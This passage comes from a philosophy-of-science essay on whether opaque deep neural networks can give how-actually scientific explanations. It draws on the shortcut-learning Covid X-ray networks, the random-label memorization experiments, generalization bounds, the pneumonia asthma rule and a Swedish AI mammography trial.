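Sullivan has also developed her own position further, in response to philosophers who doubt that a network can represent anything in the world. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) describes the worry that some parts of a network, such as its individual weights, may have no meaning, which would prevent scientists from studying the network as a stand-in for its target. Sullivan replies that networks work like toy models, the extremely simplified models that scientists use to explore an idea. Schelling's checkerboard is one, and people learn from it although it doesn't resemble any real city.

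On this view, a model doesn't have to look like its target as long as people know how to translate between them. A photograph with inverted colours is a poor likeness of a face, but anyone who knows about the inversion can learn as much from it as from an ordinary print. Likewise, if a skin cancer network relies on certain differences in pigment, doctors may infer that these differences could be a sign of melanoma.

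This is a good answer to the doubt about representation, but it isn't enough to defend the strong reading of the Negative Thesis. Doctors have to discover a fact about the network before they can translate it into a claim about moles. Sullivan relies on interpretability methods to discover such facts, and she accepts that opacity may become a problem when nobody knows the right translation. She also says that most machine learning models provide only how-possibly explanations until outside evidence connects the models to the world.

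Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks even this is too optimistic. She compares machine learning models with phenomenological models, which use data to describe a regularity without explaining what produces it. Sailors who used tide tables, for example, never doubted that the tables were linked to the tides, but they didn't know what mechanism caused the tides. Jensen therefore replaces link uncertainty with "mechanism uncertainty", meaning not knowing what causal process lies behind the connections a model has found.

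Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, draw the same comparison and argue that people mostly build machine learning models without regard to the theories of the relevant field. This describes the weather networks well but the orbit network poorly, which may be why only the orbit network yielded an explanation.

Jensen's view is a problem for both sides. If a network has learned only regularities, Sullivan's remedy won't produce an explanation, as Beisbart had already objected. But examining the whole network won't produce one either, because it contains no mechanism to find.

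### Why a faithful explanation may still mislead

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, take this further by asking what scientists could conclude from a network that predicts reliably and an explanation that correctly describes how it does so. They answer that the scientists would know what happens in the world and how the network predicts it, but not whether the world works the same way as the network.

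Their simplest case concerns networks that other researchers had trained to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays. The networks did well on test images, and saliency maps correctly showed that they relied partly on the markers that tell left from right. Images of infected and healthy people had come from different sources, which marked their X-rays differently. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance. The maps highlighted the markers in the same way as real signs of disease, so one had to know something about X-rays to tell the two apart.

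Testing at more hospitals won't always help. If sick patients everywhere lie differently on the X-ray table from healthy ones, a network that relies on posture and a network that relies on the lungs will make the same predictions at every hospital, and no number of ordinary tests can distinguish them. A sick patient who lay like a healthy one would show which network was which, but by assumption no such patient turns up. Researchers would have to create the case, for instance by having everyone lie in the same position, and they would do that only if they already suspected posture.

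Oh and Jin argue that a gap would remain even for a network that was right about every possible input. The loop and the recursive procedure for computing factorials always give the same answers, so a perfectly accurate description of the loop is no evidence that somebody else used a loop. Similarly, if a scientist's network happened to work like the world, her belief about the world's structure would be true only by luck, because a network that worked differently would have given her equally good evidence for a false belief. Designers can force a network to share the world's structure, as Lemos and colleagues partly did, but then the knowledge of that structure comes from the designers.

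This argument also applies to a simulation that anyone can read, since it might match the data perfectly and still be wrong about the mechanism. Scientists deal with this by doing experiments and drawing on what they know from elsewhere. Oh and Jin accept that a network's explanation can become a serious hypothesis with such support, but they leave open how much support would make it an established explanation.

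Understanding a network may therefore be necessary for a how-actually explanation without being sufficient, and Räz and Beisbart never said it was sufficient. Better interpretability won't by itself turn networks into explanations, because the missing evidence has to come from the world, as Sullivan has said from the start. The climate case also suggests that finding a single cause doesn't always require a detailed understanding of the model.

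Yet it often helps scientists decide which evidence to look for. The failure at the new hospitals showed that something was wrong with the X-ray networks, but the researchers had to examine what the networks were using to find out that the markers were part of the cause. When they swapped the markers between images of infected and healthy people, the predictions changed far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

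## Shuffled labels and pneumonia patients: why a model's success must be understood

Failures at new hospitals exposed the problem with the X-ray networks. Räz and Beisbart's main argument also applies to networks that have not failed yet. It has five steps.

1. Many networks generalize well, but researchers do not know why.
2. A network that succeeds for unknown reasons may be relying on spurious correlations, which help it to predict but mislead about what causes what.
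3. A network that relies on them does not explain the phenomenon, even when its predictions are correct.
4. To get a how-actually explanation from a network, scientists therefore need to know why it succeeds.
5. They don't know this at present, so they cannot use the network for how-actually explanations.

If this is right, the strong reading of the Negative Thesis is false. The paper puts the second step more strongly, inferring from our ignorance that at least some networks do succeed for the wrong reasons. That doesn't follow, since a baker who doesn't know why her bread rises may still have an excellent recipe. But the argument requires only that networks may succeed for the wrong reasons.

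A more serious difficulty is that "why a network succeeds" can mean either why large networks do well on new data at all or which features one particular network relies on. The evidence for the first step concerns the general question, but the later steps depend on an answer to the particular one. Räz and Beisbart expect a general theory to help with both.

### Networks that memorize

Their main evidence for the first step is an experiment on photographs. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten categories, such as cats and trucks. They then gave every training image a random label, which Räz and Beisbart describe as shuffling, and trained the same networks again with the same settings. One cat might now be labeled a truck and the next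 a frog, so the labels contained nothing that could help the networks classify new images.

The table gives the accuracies, in per cent, of four networks trained without the usual precautions against memorizing.

| Network | Weights (millions) | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.6 | 100 | 85.8 | 100 | 9.8 |
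| AlexNet | 1.4 | 100 | 76.1 | 99.8 | 9.9 |
| Three hidden layers | 1.7 | 100 | 52.4 | 100 | 10.5 |
| One hidden layer | 1.2 | 100 | 50.5 | 99.3 | 10.6 |

All four networks memorized the random labels almost perfectly and then did no better than guessing on the test images. Training took longer than with the true labels, but only by a small factor. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a bigger network fitted 95 per cent of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories. Networks could even fit images made of pure noise.

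To see why this troubled learning theorists, suppose a straight line passes close to a hundred points on a graph. You would trust it to predict the next point, because a line could hardly have fitted a hundred random points. Statistical learning theory explained generalization in much the same way. One of its measures, Rademacher complexity, captures how well the best function in a class can match labels chosen by coin toss, averaged over many rounds of tosses. The error on new data exceeds the training error by at most an amount that grows with this measure. For networks that can fit any labels, the measure is near its maximum, and this limit guarantees only that the error will be at most 100 per cent.

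An older measure, the VC dimension, has the same problem. A third approach measures how much the trained model depends on any single example, but the standard version of this measure doesn't depend on the labels, so it can't distinguish the two cases either.

The experiment also weakens Sullivan's claim that modellers know enough because they know how they trained the network. Common training precautions help, but they don't explain most of a network's success. Altering the training images slightly and penalizing large weights raised the small Inception network's test accuracy only from 86 to 89 per cent, and the ImageNet network still memorized about 90 per cent of the random labels with precautions switched on.

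### What theory now explains

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that theorists had the tools to explain this result all along. Some long-standing bounds depend on how simple the trained network is, and not on everything that a network of its size could fit. One way to measure simplicity is the size C, in bits, of the smallest file to which someone manages to compress the network. With n training examples, and errors written as fractions between 0 and 1,

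error on new data ≤ training error + √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails.

Suppose a network fits all 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 and compresses to 8,000 bits. With δ set to 0.05, the formula limits its error on new images to about 24 per cent. Recording 50,000 random choices among ten labels takes about 166,000 bits, so nobody can expect to compress a network that has memorized random labels below that size, and the formula gives a useless limit of 107 per cent. These figures are illustrative, but Wilson cites a real bound of 16.6 per cent for a network with millions of weights.

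So theorists can now distinguish the two kinds of network. It is harder to explain why training finds a simple network when countless complicated ones would fit the data equally well. Wilson thinks that the weight settings that generalize vastly outnumber those that don't, but considers it an open question why larger networks seem to tend more strongly towards simple solutions.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved a result of this kind. Suppose a network's weights are chosen at random from all the settings that fit the training data. If a much smaller network could give the right answers, the large one will usually generalize, given enough data, because there are so many ways to build the small network into the large one that a random choice will probably hit one of them. Nobody could train a network like this in practice, and real training may have further advantages.

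Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, analyse real training instead. They show that some of the error remaining on the training data has no effect on predictions for new data, so noise that ends up there does no harm. Where the error does affect predictions, the network steadily picks up patterns that many examples share, while the quirks of individual examples push it in different directions and largely cancel out. The theory relies on quantities computed from a particular training run, so it seems better suited to explaining a success afterwards than to predicting it.

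The first step of Räz and Beisbart's argument is therefore weaker than it was in 2022, but it still has support. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are optimistic about the field's future but say that understanding "remains primitive". Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, says that theory often fails to specify in advance when networks will generalize or remain reliable. Some ignorance may be permanent. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, point out that small differences in the starting weights can change the whole course of training, and that removing this sensitivity would change how networks learn.

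A doctor cannot learn from any of this theory which features a particular network uses. Räz and Beisbart show why that matters with a medical case.

### The asthma rule

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, they rated a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived 86 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for logistic regression, a simple method that gives each feature a single weight.

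The project also tested a less accurate program that learned readable rules. One rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk about the project, the researchers asked the doctors about this rule, and the doctors thought the pattern was probably real even though they considered asthma a serious danger for someone with pneumonia. Hospitals usually admitted such patients at once, often straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that sent asthmatics home because of this pattern would have denied them the treatment that lowered their risk.

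Räz and Beisbart aren't quite accurate in presenting this as a concrete example of a deep neural network that succeeds for the wrong reasons. The rule-learning program revealed the pattern, and nobody found it by examining a network. Caruana and colleagues infer that the networks had "certainly" learned it too, though Caruana writes "probably" in the slides of a talk (2017). The inference is reasonable, because the networks learned from the same data and logistic regression also picked up the pattern. But the team rejected the networks before they could harm any patients.

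The team could have dealt with the asthma problem by, for example, removing that feature and retraining. They rejected the networks because there might be similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for instance, might also receive especially intensive treatment, and a network might classify them as safe to stay at home. In the logistic regression model, the researchers could see the weight for asthma and change it.

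The case supports Räz and Beisbart because accurate predictions hid a dangerous pattern that a readable model exposed. It also supports Sullivan, because the researchers discovered the problem without looking inside the network. They used a second model and asked people who knew how hospitals treat asthma. Opacity also did not cause the problem, since the readable models had learned the same pattern.

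It isn't clear that the models were wrong, because asthmatics did die less often under the care they were getting. Whether a correlation is misleading can depend on the question the model is used to answer. Caruana (2022) says that a later pneumonia model with the same pattern is good for health insurers, who want to know what will happen under existing care, but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

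### What an error bound would prove

Räz and Beisbart argue that a better theory of generalization would help with cases like this. They say that if someone proved that a network does well even in the worst case, the network probably wouldn't rely on spurious correlations, at least for the most part.

An invented example casts doubt on this. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 pneumonia patients, of whom 100 have asthma. All the asthmatics receive intensive care, and 5 of them die. Of the 900 others, 99 die. A model learns to assign asthmatics a 5 per cent risk of dying and everyone else 11 per cent. It will probably do about as well on the next thousand patients, as long as the doctors treat them the same way.

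Now suppose the hospital starts sending home everyone with a predicted risk below 8 per cent. All the asthmatics go home, and 30 out of 100 die, although the model predicted 5 deaths.

A bound would not have revealed the problem. Suppose the model learned from 10,000 patients and its rule takes up 100 bits. By the formula above, its error on new patients would very probably exceed its training error by at most 6 percentage points. But the formula assumes that new patients resemble the old ones, including in how doctors treat them. The asthma pattern holds in both groups, so relying on it does not increase the model's error on new patients. It may even tighten the bound, because "asthma means low risk" is a short rule. Madhow and Wang's theorem also assumes that all the data come from the same source.

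The "worst case" in such theorems usually covers an unlucky draw of training data but not a change in treatment. The theorems also limit only the average error over all patients. Asthmatics make up a tenth of the patients here, so a model that misclassified every one of them could still have an average error of only 10 per cent.

Nguyen also points out that theorists cannot reliably tell when new data differ too much from a neural network's training data, and that a high test score may come from a shortcut, as with image classifiers that recognize cows much better on grass than on a beach. One could prove a bound that covers a change in treatment, but only by assuming something about how asthmatics would fare without intensive care. Doctors know roughly what would happen, but hospital records may not show it, and Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to vary patients'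 care just to collect such data.

The claim about bounds therefore fails as stated. The rest of the argument can still hold without it if the first step claims only that researchers often don't know which features a particular network relies on. A general theory of generalization might then be neither necessary nor sufficient for using a network to explain things.

### A problem with the model or with the link?

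Sullivan could say that the asthma pattern is a case of link uncertainty, because the researchers lacked evidence about how the model's prediction related to the danger of pneumonia until the doctors supplied it. Räz and Beisbart anticipate this objection. They reply that researchers also don't know which features a network picks up or how it combines them, and that this concerns how the model behaves for any input, however the model relates to a particular target.

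They add that the two problems can't be cleanly separated. Learning how a network is connected to the world usually helps someone understand the network better, and a person who understands the network can use what they know about the world to judge that connection. They conclude that accepting the Positive Thesis undermines the Negative Thesis.

In the slides for *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig question the first part of this reply. They distinguish how a model works from what it has learned, and argue that what it has learned does concern its link to the target. For example, someone who knows that a network assigns asthmatics a lower risk knows something it has learned about these patients. A researcher could know this without being able to follow the computation.

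The second part of the reply is stronger. If the two problems are entangled, it is hard to blame a failure on link uncertainty alone, as Sullivan does. But it is equally hard to blame it on opacity alone. To defeat the Negative Thesis, Räz and Beisbart would need cases where scientists can establish the link only by understanding the network better. The pneumonia case isn't one, because a different model revealed the pattern. The X-ray case comes closer, since the researchers had to find out what the networks responded to.

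Sullivan does not appear to have answered this reply directly. In her later work on representation, she relies on interpretability methods to find out what a network has learned, which suggests that she would accept at least part of the reply.

### Using opaque models to make decisions

Räz and Beisbart write mainly about science, but the pneumonia researchers had a decision to make. A hospital may want to act on a prediction even if it can't use the model to explain anything.

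Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models...* (2019) that people should avoid opaque models when a mistake could do serious harm. She says an explanation added afterwards can't be entirely faithful to the model, because an entirely faithful explanation could replace it. She also argues that readable models don't have to be less accurate, especially when the data consist of meaningful categories such as age and blood pressure.

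Caruana and colleagues provide some support for this. Their newer model adds up separate scores for each feature and for a few pairs of features. Doctors can look at a graph of each score, and if they don't trust the one for asthma, they can set it to zero. On data from 14,199 pneumonia patients, this model ranked a patient who died above a survivor 85.7 per cent of the time, slightly better than the 84.6 per cent for an opaque random forest. It also assigned lower risks to people with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, possibly for the same reason as with asthma. But the researchers in the 1990s had no such model, and by choosing readability they gave up a good deal of accuracy on one of their datasets.

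Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma take the opposite view, known as computational reliabilism. They hold that researchers are justified in believing a system's results if the process behind it yields trustworthy results most of the time, even if nobody knows how it works (quoted in Doboszewski and Elder 2026, *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*). Doboszewski and Elder accept this for opaque methods in astronomy, provided other methods can check the results independently.

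However, a model's good record is evidence of its reliability only for a particular use. The pneumonia networks reliably predicted deaths under existing care, but that didn't make them reliable for deciding who could safely go home. In *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, Scorzato (2024) objects more generally that every estimate of reliability depends on assumptions that statistics alone cannot justify, and concludes that people can't plausibly assess a model's reliability unless they can interpret the model.

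Another defence of opaque models is that doctors are opaque too. In *Transparency in algorithmic and human decision-making*, John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) suggest that critics apply a double standard when they ask more of algorithms than of people. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) gives the example of a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She can point to the plaques, describe her training and cite her record, but she can't report everything in her mind that led to the diagnosis. Peters thinks explanation methods could provide similar reasons for a network's output.

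This is a fair objection to anyone who demands complete transparency. But if a doctor had called asthmatics low-risk, a colleague could have asked why, and the doctor could have explained that they were given intensive care. None of the pneumonia models, readable or not, contained that information.

Sullivan later took a position between these views, holding that higher stakes call for more evidence and more transparency. This fits the pneumonia case well, but a randomized trial can sometimes provide evidence so strong that transparency matters less.

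*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial with about 106,000 women in Sweden. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, while pairs of radiologists without AI detected 73.8 per cent. The AI did not lead to more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI, although this difference could be due to chance.

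The trial applies Mill's method of difference to the use of the model. Because women were randomly assigned to screening with or without AI support, the two groups should have been alike in other respects, and the AI is the likely reason for the higher detection rate. This conclusion holds whichever features the model uses. The trial can't show whether the benefit would carry over to other countries, scanners or versions of the software, and it doesn't explain anything about breast cancer.

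The pneumonia researchers had also planned a clinical trial. It might well have exposed the asthma problem, but only after some asthmatics had gone home without the care they needed. The researchers therefore allowed only readable models into the trial. The danger was smaller in the Swedish trial, where radiologists still examined the images.
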